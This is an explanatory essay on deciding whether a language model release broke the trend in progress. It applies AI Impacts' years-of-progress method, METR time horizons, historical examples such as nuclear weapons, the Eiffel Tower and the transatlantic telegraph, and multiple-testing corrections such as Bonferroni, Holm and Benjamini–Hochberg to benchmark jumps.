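# Deciding whether a language model release broke the trend when only some benchmarks show a jump

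## How a jump is measured in years of progress

Developers and outside evaluators compare each new language model with its predecessors using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. As The Indian Express explained in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies for years tested their models on mathematics, legal questions and summarising, and compared the scores with those of rivals. An important release now comes with results on dozens of benchmarks, and these results often disagree. The model may be far ahead of the earlier pace on a few benchmarks and about where one would have expected on the others, which leaves open whether the release broke the trend.

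In May 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model stood out on METR's chart of software tasks, and some observers reacted with alarm. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Both observations can be correct. Comparing them requires a measure of jump size that works across benchmarks with unrelated units. One solution, from research on the history of technology, is to convert the gain into years of progress at the earlier pace.

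### Records and trend lines

A metric is any quantity that people track over time, such as a benchmark score, the height of the tallest building or the price of a book. The record is the best value reached by a given date. A new model that scores below the record doesn't change it, however much the model improves on its predecessor. Researchers fit a trend line to the earlier records and extend it to predict later ones.

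Benchmarks are poorly suited to tracking long trends. According to Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models usually ace a new test before long, so it no longer separates the best of them, and someone writes a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, a metric that can span several generations of models. Skilled people first work through a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and the researchers record how long the successful attempts take. The models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a given time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.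 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone; models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues found that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This growth is exponential, so it appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal factors.

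### The calculation

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied past technologies from sailing ships to superconductors to learn how often progress comes abruptly. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure with a small example:

1. Take the last record and its date. In the example it stands at 600 units and is five years old.
2. Work out the earlier yearly rate of progress, here two units a year.
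3. Divide the gain of the new record by that rate. The new record is 800 units, so the gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed. Five years went by, so the new record came 95 years early.

In one line:

years-of-progress value = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

A record that arrives on schedule has a value of zero, and a late one has a negative value. For a metric that grows exponentially, the same arithmetic applies to its logarithm. Suppose the record time horizon is two hours and doubles every seven months, and a model reaches 16 hours one year later. The gain is three doublings, or 21 months of progress. Only 12 months have passed, so the model is nine months early.

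Step two requires the most judgement. AI Impacts used the average rate between the last record and an earlier one that a researcher chose, rather than fitting a line to all the data. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the rate used for a 1992 record might be measured from 1967. The researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly called for something else, and leaned toward the exponential in ambiguous cases. They required at least two earlier points, since a single point has no slope. The choice of period can change the result a great deal. At four units a year, the record of 800 in the example would come 45 years early instead of 95.

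Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up after stagnation does not count as a jump. If a metric stands still for 100 years and then makes all of the missed progress at once, the gain is worth 100 years, 100 years have passed, and the jump is zero years. The formula measures how early a value arrived, and this one arrived on its expected date, even though people who lived through the change would surely have called it sudden.

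AI Impacts called a jump of more than ten years of progress a moderate discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years a large discontinuity, so the example above falls just short of large. These thresholds suit metrics with centuries of history, but they are nearly unreachable on a metric that improves quickly. With a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a discontinuous model would need a time horizon some 145,000 times as long as the trend predicted for its release date. If the trend predicted one hour, the model would need to complete tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. A finding that no release has been discontinuous in this sense is therefore weak evidence about whether any of them was surprising. Analysts of language models usually measure jumps in months.

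The number of years alone does not establish a clear break either. If the earlier data are sparse or fit no consistent curve, a new point that misses the line is unsurprising. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher judge subjectively whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend, and called those that were "robust". Ship size shows why the researchers wanted this judgement. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 against linear or exponential trends, but none against a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than any exponential. The steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years early against an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbolic one.

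### The choice of scale

The choice of scale causes the same trouble for benchmarks that report the percentage of correct answers. Suppose the record on a language benchmark rises from 70% to 80% in two years, and a new model reaches 95% half a year later. Measured in percentage points, the record had been rising by five a year, so the new model's 15-point gain equals three years of progress. Because it took only half a year, the model is 2.5 years early.

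Percentage points may be the wrong unit, however. A model that goes from 80% to 95% cuts its error rate from 20% to 5%, which is arguably a greater feat than going from 50% to 65%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, account for this. The log-odds are ln(70/30) = 0.847 for a score of 70%, ln(80/20) = 1.386 for 80%, and ln(95/5) = 2.944 for 95%. The earlier rate is (1.386 − 0.847) ÷ 2 = 0.270 a year. At that rate, the gain of 1.558 from 80% to 95% equals about 5.8 years of progress, and after subtracting half a year the model is about 5.3 years early.

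Two further scales, the logarithm of the error rate and its reciprocal, are also defensible, and the same three scores give four different answers:

| Scale | Record of 70% | Record of 80% | New score of 95% | Earlier yearly rate | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 70 | 80 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Log-odds | 0.847 | 1.386 | 2.944 | 0.270 | 5.3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | −1.204 | −1.609 | −2.996 | −0.203 | 6.3 |
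| 1 ÷ error rate | 3.33 | 5 | 20 | 0.83 | 17.5 |

The model is a moderate discontinuity only on the last scale. We cannot tell from the data which scale is right, because the two earlier records fit a straight line on every scale, so the result is hardly robust.

The number of years a jump represents can depend on how progress is measured. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual image-labelling contest, with an error rate of 16.4%. Every team in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts this improvement at three years of progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts thought the raw rate the least plausible of the three measures, since cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. All three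 values are below the ten-year threshold, so the choice of measure did not change the verdict.

The choice of scale can change how many years of progress a jump represents. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the record time for travelling around the world. The first circumnavigation by plane to take the record, in 1931, was 11 years early when measured in days and 40.5 years early on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the values were one year and 27.5 years. There is good reason to distrust the values measured in days, because a straight line through travel times eventually predicts a negative time. Percentage points have a similar defect. If the record is 80% and rises five points a year, even a perfect score is only four years of progress, so no model could be ten years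 early.

Log-odds have no such ceiling, but near the top they become very sensitive to small changes in score. In the invented benchmark, going from 95% to 96% counts as almost 0.9 years of progress in log-odds, compared with 0.2 years in percentage points. On a test of a hundred questions, that step is a single answer, so one faulty question could move the result by most of a year.

### Jumps, leads and accelerations

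A years-of-progress value measures a jump from the previous record. Analysts of language models more often fit a line to all earlier records and report how much earlier a model reached its value than the line predicted, which they call being ahead of trend. If both methods use the same yearly rate, the new record's lead over the line equals the previous record's lead plus the size of the jump. A model can therefore be well ahead of trend without any jump of its own if the previous record was already well ahead.

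Conversely, a small record can make a return to trend look like a jump. Suppose that a metric rises by two units a year to 600 and then stagnates. After 49 years someone sets a record of 601, and a year later another system reaches 700. The old line predicted 700 for that year, so the new record is exactly on trend. Measured from 601, though, it is a jump of 99 ÷ 2 − 1 = 48.5 years. Without the record of 601, the jump would have been zero. Small records are frequent on AI benchmarks, so this can easily happen. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this possibility for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index and may simply have caught up.

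A model's lead over the trend line is also only as precise as the measurement of its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, lay above the earlier trend with a time horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At a doubling time of seven months, the ends of that interval are more than two years of progress apart, far more than the model's lead over the trend. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

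An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, and a single release cannot establish one. If a metric has gained ten points a year and stands at 40, the next three yearly records might be 70, 80 and 90, which is a jump of two years' progress followed by a return to the old pace. They might instead be 60, 80 and 100, which is a doubling of the pace. In the second year the record is 80 in both cases, two years ahead of the old trend, so distinguishing them requires the records from the years before and after. The difference matters for prediction because the lead stays at two years in the first case and keeps growing in the second.

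A jump can also come with a faster rate of progress. A 1987 superconductor raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress, and according to AI Impacts the rate went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year at about that time. The Fairey Delta 2, a British aircraft, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's yearly growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. To allow for such changes, AI Impacts used a rule of thumb. It kept the old rate after one discontinuity and started a new, faster trend after two in a row.

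The time horizon trend, for example, became steeper without one conspicuous jump. Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but they had only six data points to support this. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 update, reports that a larger set of tasks and models confirmed the speedup, with growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

Mythos Preview at first looked like it could be either a one-time jump or a lasting acceleration. Todd put it at about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, a jump of four months, and thought a fluke or an unusually large training run more likely than a lasting acceleration. Such a run would bring future progress forward once without changing the pace afterwards. In November 2026 METR reported on a longer series that includes models Anthropic has not released. METR estimated that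 scores on Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but argued that the unreleased models rule this out. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

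## When a jump on one metric is enough

A years-of-progress value is calculated for one metric, so a language model with scores on forty benchmarks has forty values. Calling the release itself discontinuous requires a rule that turns them into one verdict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes "some progress metric" substantially above the extrapolation of past progress. AI Impacts uses the same criterion in the main finding of its historical investigation, which is that it knows of ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century "in at least one interesting metric".

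This is the one-metric rule. Write D(e, m) for the years-of-progress value of event e on metric m, and M for the set of interesting metrics. Then:

e is discontinuous if D(e, m) > 10 years for at least one m in M

This rule compares only the largest value across the metrics in M with the threshold. Adding a metric to M can therefore turn a negative verdict into a positive one, but never the reverse. One jump is enough for a positive verdict, so only a negative verdict requires checking every metric in M. For example, AI Impacts found that breech-loading rifles brought no jump in firing rate, because other guns of the time fired about as fast, but it could not rule out a jump on some related metric that nobody had checked.

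### What AI Impacts counted

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from a Facebook question, a Quora question, a public bounty, conversations and image searches for steep graphs. Around fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. The completed part consists of 21 case studies, among them bridges, books, explosives and chess programs, and covers 38 trends. AI Impacts gives these totals:

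| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

There are about 1.4 discontinuities per event, both overall (88 ÷ 63) and among the large and robust ones (14 ÷ 10). In the second group, three events account for all four extra jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, jumped on three measures of structure height, which were identical that early in history. The steamship Great Eastern jumped on both tonnage and displacement, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight jumped on the speed of both passengers and military payloads. The ratio therefore reflects how many overlapping metrics the researchers tracked more than how widely an event's effects spread.

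*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts events because researchers can define arbitrarily many similar trends, so the number of discontinuities means little except as a share of the trends examined. Each event counts once, even if it moves several versions of a metric.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large robust discontinuity at some point, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to have one. So they regard 32% as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. Such jumps were much rarer among individual data points, making up on average 1.4% of the new points in a trend.

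### The same event on different metrics

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump, and they did jump on energy per weight. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion from one unit of its mass. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached around 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress on an exponential trend, and more than three thousand on the alternatives the researchers tried.

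AI Impacts concluded that nuclear weapons did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives. By 1946 the United States had built nine bombs of about 20 kilotons each. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $20 billion in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent when spread over those bombs. Without development costs, one more bomb cost perhaps $335 million, or $16,800 per ton. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. The evidence is weak because the price of a bomb comes from an anecdote, the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, and there are too few prices over time to calculate a trend.

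Buildings allow a cleaner comparison, because the height is the same and only the definition of the record changes. A building, in the usual definition, has floors and people use it to live or work in. A freestanding structure can also be a tower or a chimney, but not a mast held up by guy wires. Records can also cover everything ever built or only what is still standing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks four combinations, with these values in years of progress:

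| Record | Eiffel Tower (1889) | Empire State Building (1931) | Burj Khalifa (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest structure ever | about 10,000 | 19 | under 10 |
| Tallest freestanding structure ever | about 10,000 | 19 | 32 |
| Tallest freestanding structure still standing | 54 | 19 | 35 |
| Tallest building ever | not a building | 10 | 90 |

The Eiffel Tower rose 131 metres above the previous record holder, the five-year-old Washington Monument. The record for the tallest structure ever built had grown by an average of 1.4 centimetres a year between about 10,000 BC and 1884, so 131 metres was about 9,450 years of progress at that rate. The record among structures still standing had fallen when medieval spires were damaged, but from 1874 it climbed by 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, 131 metres was 59 years of progress, or a jump of 54 years after subtracting the five since the Washington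 Monument was built. The researchers judged only the 54-year jump to be robust, because the tallest-ever record had barely moved for centuries and there was no clear trend to depart from. The Eiffel Tower is therefore not among the ten events, although it has one of the largest values in the collection.

The size of the jump made by the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, differs between metrics mostly because the previous records were set at different times. The previous tallest building was five years old, but the previous tallest freestanding structure dated from 1975, so on that metric we subtract 34 years of expected progress from the jump. Among all structures, radio and television masts had already passed 600 metres in the 1960s, and a tower of 830 metres was less than ten years ahead of the trend.

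The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a huge advance for short messages but no improvement for long ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts it 2,085 years ahead of trend for a message of 140 characters. But Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took 16 hours to send. A fast steamship crossed in about nine days, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. President Buchanan's reply of 149 words took only 10 hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), and at that speed the break-even length is about 3,200 words. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in the product of bandwidth and distance, a common measure of telecommunications performance.

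A metric can also jump when the technology behind it has been improving steadily. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew from North America to Ireland in a modified bomber, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Their flight put the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of trend, yet the airspeed record shows no jump of more than ten years until 1956. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster for years but could not cross the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to cross at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Once planes had the range, the transatlantic record reflected all their earlier gains in speed at once. Benchmarks that give credit only for a finished task can jump in the same way when a model becomes just reliable enough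 to get through the last step.

### Why one metric might suffice

The case for the one-metric rule rests on three premises, which deserve separate treatment because they support different amounts of it.

An event is discontinuous only on a particular metric, because the formula for years of progress uses a record, a rate and a date that all belong to a metric. The atomic bomb has a years-of-progress value only on a specific metric, such as energy per weight or cost per ton. Saying that the bomb was not discontinuous "overall" is therefore an objection only if the objector also says how to combine the metrics. It is hard to dispute that discontinuities are specific to metrics, but this doesn't favour the one-metric rule over a rule that requires a jump on most metrics.

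A jump on one metric can have large consequences if the metric is important. Grace (2015) points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a nuclear weapon requires one plane where a rain of small bombs requires many, and that the planes and crews appear to cost far more than the bombs. High energy per weight let one plane replace many, even though the cost of the explosive was unremarkable. Similarly, a language model that jumped only in its ability to break into computer systems would change what an attacker could do, even if its scores in law and medicine were on trend.

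Averaging hides a jump on a single metric. Suppose a model is 40 years ahead of trend on one of twenty metrics and on trend on the other nineteen. The mean is two years and the median is zero, both well below the ten-year threshold. If that metric is the one that matters, using either summary leads to the wrong conclusion.

A single jump is also worth taking seriously because it may make continued fast progress on that metric more likely. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate at least once, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick count, though, and the researchers had selected the trends because they looked abrupt.

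The premise about consequences is the weakest of the three, because it establishes only that a jump on one metric *can* have large consequences. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 was 227 years ahead of the trend in the altitude of man-made objects, but its shells were small and it was accurate enough only to hit a city. Both events are among the ten. Penicillin made syphilis much less unpleasant to treat, but American deaths from the disease showed no jump of more than ten years. A jump on a metric is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for large effects. The premises support a narrower rule, that one jump is enough if there is independent reason to think the consequences depend on that metric. The phrase "at least one interesting metric" expresses this rule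 only if "interesting" means that there is such a reason.

### Contrived metrics

If a jump on any metric counted, nearly every release would be discontinuous. Suppose the best score on a 1,000-question benchmark rises from 50% to 55% to 60% in successive years, and a new model scores 65% a year later. That model is exactly on trend. Suppose it answers 80 questions that every earlier model missed, while missing some that they had solved. If someone publishes those 80 questions as a new benchmark, the earlier models score 0% and the new one scores 100%. Dividing that jump by the earlier rate of progress, which is zero, gives no finite answer, and a small enough positive rate makes the jump as large as one likes. The same method works for every release that solves anything new.

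AI Impacts anticipated the problem and set aside three kinds of metric that it expected to contain many discontinuities for uninteresting reasons. AI Impacts gives an example of each:

- **Obscure metrics constructed to contain a jump**, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer from one grocery shop to one researcher's street, over the period in which her household discovered that the shop was cheapest.
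- **Metrics very far from anyone's concern**, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.
- **Metrics very close to one that already has a jump**, such as explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb.

The ban on constructed metrics rules out the invented benchmark of 80 questions, but it can be hard to tell constructing a metric from choosing one. The researchers chose metrics partly because they seemed likely to contain a jump, and usually after the event. They also had to specify the details of each metric. They settled on a 140-character message "somewhat arbitrarily", and they expected that restricting the metric to the Atlantic would make a jump more likely, since it excluded systems that worked only on land.

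One way to tell whether a jump on a single metric is enough is to change the metric's definition slightly and see if the jump remains. At the speed of the Queen's message, a 140-character telegram takes about four hours and a 280-character one about eight, both far faster than a nine-day crossing. The telegraph loses its advantage only for messages of well over a thousand words. The jump in seltzer deliveries disappears if we count deliveries on the next street instead. The 80-question benchmark also fails this test, because a fresh set of equally hard questions would not consist only of ones the new model happens to get right. AI Impacts makes a similar check when it judges whether a trend is robust, but it does not formally require the metrics themselves to pass one.

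Excluding near-duplicate metrics matters less under the one-metric rule, which counts an event once whether it jumps on one copy of a metric or five. Extra copies still inflate the number of discontinuities, and they matter a great deal under rules that count or average metrics.

The remaining requirement is that somebody cares about the metric. This rules out metrics like fish in Times Square, but people care about different things. An air force planning a raid cares about explosive power per kilogram, while a treasury cares about explosive power per dollar. In 1858, a bank might have cared about sending a price in ten words, and a newspaper about sending a full report of a debate in Parliament. Each could judge the same event by its own metric and reach a different verdict.

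### Who decides what is interesting

The AI Impacts researchers followed no formal procedure for selecting cases. This was reasonable because they wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large discontinuities, rather than how common they are in a well-defined class of metrics. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibres from seeds, AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new design might improve, including the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds ginned per person per day. The researchers tentatively doubted that it was a large discontinuity in cost per value of cotton, and they gave no verdict on the other metrics.

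The researchers often set a metric aside because they could not find its history, which favours quantities that people recorded for other reasons, such as heights, speeds and weights. The seven-thousand-year jump in explosives was in energy per mass, which had a usable record. Grace thought energy per dollar might be a better measure of progress if the goal was to explode things cheaply, but price data from before the Second World War were surprisingly scarce. She also named measures closer still to what people wanted, such as destruction per dollar and the probability of winning the war, but did not attempt them.

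In AI Impacts' collection of 38 trends, jumps were concentrated on the metrics furthest from the purpose of the activity. The researchers classed 16 of the trends as product features, meaning characteristics that are good for a product to have but do not come close to capturing its purpose, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six other trends approximated the purpose of a product, such as the cotton ginned per person per day, and had two discontinuities between them, neither of them large. The comparison is rough because the groups are small and the ship and height trends among the features overlap heavily.

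Grace had guessed this in 2015. She reasoned that when people care about a metric, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually many small ones to find, so progress is smoother on measures that people care about more. She thought nuclear weapons might be an exception, because the cost of delivering an explosion, including planes and crews, might have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

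If Grace's guess is right, the number of jumps the rule finds depends on how strictly we read "interesting". A loose reading includes many product features and finds many jumps, though a good number of them had little effect on anything. We would find few jumps if we counted only measures close to what people want. The list of ten events would probably be shorter under that stricter reading, but nobody can say by how much without data on those measures.

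The rule is still usable if the person applying it states which metric jumped and why that metric matters, instead of only calling the technology discontinuous. For example, "Nuclear weapons were discontinuous in energy per weight, which determines how much one plane can destroy" names the metric and gives a reason for caring about it that does not depend on the size of the jump. Others can check and dispute both parts. The reason is most convincing if somebody gave it before the event. AI Impacts could rarely meet that standard because it was looking back over centuries, but evaluators of language models often can. METR proposed the time horizon a year before it measured Mythos Preview, so the metric can't have been built to fit that model.

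## How searching many metrics produces a jump

Analysts often choose their metrics after seeing the results, looking through dozens of scores and writing about the ones that stand out. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) described the same tendency among researchers in general, and cited a survey of medical journals in which it had led to exaggerated differences between treatments. Some scores will stand out even if a new model is on trend on every benchmark, and the chance of this is easy to calculate.

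### The chance of a false jump

Suppose a model is on trend on every metric, but noise makes each metric look like a jump with probability p. A given metric then shows no jump with probability 1 − p. If the metrics are independent, so that a fluke on one makes a fluke on another no more likely, all m of them show no jump with probability (1 − p)^m. This gives

chance of at least one false jump = 1 − (1 − p)^m

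*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) works this out for twenty tests at the conventional false-positive rate of 5%. The chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. An analyst who applied the one-metric rule to twenty independent metrics would therefore call nearly two-thirds of on-trend releases discontinuous.

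The 5% is a convention that wasn't derived from benchmarks. Another possible value for p comes from AI Impacts, which found that on average 1.4% of the new data points in a historical trend were large robust discontinuities. At that rate, the chance that at least one of twenty metrics shows a jump is about 25%.

| Number of independent metrics | p = 5% | p = 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4% |
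| 5 | 23% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 40 | 87% | 43% |
| 100 | 99% | 76% |

The rate of 1.4% per data point may not apply to benchmarks. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump, so an arbitrary trend probably has a lower rate, although the researchers may also have missed some jumps in trends they followed only for limited periods. Measured per year, the same trends had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities each, so twenty such trends would have only a 2% chance of producing one in a given year. Old technologies often went decades without a new record, while a popular benchmark can get several in a year.

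AI Impacts counted jumps of more than a century of progress that its researchers believed were real, but p in the formula should be the rate of false alarms at the analyst's threshold. For language models, that threshold is usually a few months of progress, which noise can cross far more easily. The 25% therefore illustrates how quickly a small rate adds up, but is a poor estimate for any actual release. The formula also assumes that benchmarks are independent. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on similar ones, so twenty benchmarks offer fewer than twenty separate chances of a fluke.

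### Spurious and unrepresentative jumps

A jump can mislead in two ways. A spurious jump comes from noise or a badly estimated trend rather than a real leap on that metric. An unrepresentative jump is real, but the metric is a poor indicator of broader progress.

Cotton ginning provides a likely example of a spurious jump. Innovations in 1747 and 1788 appear to have put the amount ginned per person per day more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts warns that these values could easily come from ignorance of early developments. If an unrecorded gin from 1730 was nearly as good as the one from 1747, the 1747 jump disappears. Small samples can also produce spurious jumps on benchmarks. A model that can answer 80% of a certain kind of question will score 84 or more on a random set of 100 almost one time in five. If the record had been rising by five points a year, the four points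 gained by chance would look like 0.8 years of progress.

Argon flashes, an extremely bright source of artificial light, were roughly a thousand years ahead of the trend in maximum light intensity, but this jump seems unrepresentative. The measurement may be sound, but it would be wrong to conclude that lighting in general had leapt forward, because people rarely use argon flashes to light rooms.

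Statistical correction helps only against spurious jumps, which arise by chance. A large, real improvement on an odd benchmark is very unlikely to be chance, so it will survive any correction, and testing the model on more questions of the same kind only makes the result more certain. To find out whether a jump is unrepresentative, we have to look at other metrics or at what people want the model for.

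### Correcting for the number of tests

The usual corrections work on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, and here the null hypothesis is that nothing changed. Benjamini and Hochberg take their worked example from a trial of 421 heart attack patients, which compared a new schedule for one clot-dissolving drug with the standard schedule for another. The trial made fifteen comparisons of events after treatment began, such as bleeding, allergic reactions and deaths in hospital. Nine of the fifteen p-values were below 0.05. These are the five smallest, with the thresholds that three common corrections would set for them:

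| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

The Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold for each p-value by dividing the tolerated error rate α by the number of tests. For 15 tests and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.0033. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive is at most 15 × 0.0033 ≈ 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Three results pass, one on allergic reactions and two on bleeding.

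**Holm's method** sorts the p-values and relaxes the threshold after each rejection. The smallest p-value has to be below α/15, the next below α/14, then α/13, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis is still at most α. If four of the fifteen null hypotheses are true, for example, the procedure can have rejected at most the eleven false ones before it wrongly rejects a true one, so the threshold is then at most α/4. The chance that any of the four true hypotheses has a p-value below α/4 is at most α. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, recommends his method wherever people use Bonferroni's, because it never rejects fewer hypotheses. In his example with ten tests, four effects are large, two are moderate and four are absent. Bonferroni's method detects both moderate effects 44% of the time and Holm's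 57%. In the heart attack trial, the two methods keep the same three results.

**Benjamini–Hochberg** instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each rank by α/15 to get a threshold. It then finds the largest p-value below its threshold and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. Here the fourth result, the comparison of deaths in hospital, passes because its p-value of 0.0095 is below its threshold of 0.0133. The trial's conclusion was partly based on this comparison.

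The choice between these methods depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Benjamini and Hochberg write that limiting the chance of any error matters when a single wrong inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. The one-metric rule is such a case and needs Bonferroni or Holm, because one false jump is enough to make an on-trend release count as discontinuous. An analyst who only lists the benchmarks on which a model seems to have jumped can use Benjamini–Hochberg, and at a false discovery rate of 5% should expect about one in twenty entries on such lists to be wrong. However, Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independent tests, and tests on different benchmarks are not independent.

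All three methods need the total number of tests, including those on metrics the analyst looked at but did not mention. Benjamini and Hochberg also assume that the researcher knows the hypotheses in advance. If someone inspects forty charts and publishes the three most striking, dividing the significance threshold by three corrects for almost none of the search.

### From years of progress to probabilities

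Holm's procedure requires only that we can calculate a significance level for each test, which we can't do from a years-of-progress value alone. That value measures how early a record arrived, but not how often records arrive that early by chance. A record six months early is remarkable on a metric whose past records all came within a month of the trend line, but ordinary on one whose past records regularly came half a year early or late.

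To turn the value into a probability we need a null distribution, which is the spread of values we would expect if nothing had changed. One could assume that deviations from the trend follow a bell curve, but a handful of records cannot confirm its shape. A walk-forward test avoids the assumption by rerunning the analysis at each past release:

1. Choose a past release and discard everything published after it.
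2. Fit the trend to the records before that release, using the same rules as for the new model, and calculate how early the release was.
3. Repeat this for every past release that has enough earlier records to define a trend.
4. Count the past values that are at least as large as the new model's. Add one to this count and divide by the number of past releases plus one.

The result is a p-value if, under the null hypothesis, the new release is just another draw from the same series. Adding one counts the new release itself. Discarding the later data is essential because a line fitted today passes close to the old records, which helped to determine it. The old deviations then look smaller than they did at the time, and nearly any new model looks exceptional by comparison.

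The test can also account for the search across metrics. We rerun the whole search at each past release and keep only the largest value it finds. Suppose that at ten past releases the largest lead on any of twenty benchmarks was 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 3, 8, 5 and 4 months. A new model is seven months ahead on one benchmark, more than any model has ever been on that benchmark. Two of the ten past releases had a largest lead of at least seven months, so the p-value is (2 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1), or 27%, and the new model's best result is not unusual for a search of this size. This version needs no separate correction for testing many benchmarks. It also doesn't assume that the benchmarks are independent, since correlated benchmarks were correlated at past releases too.

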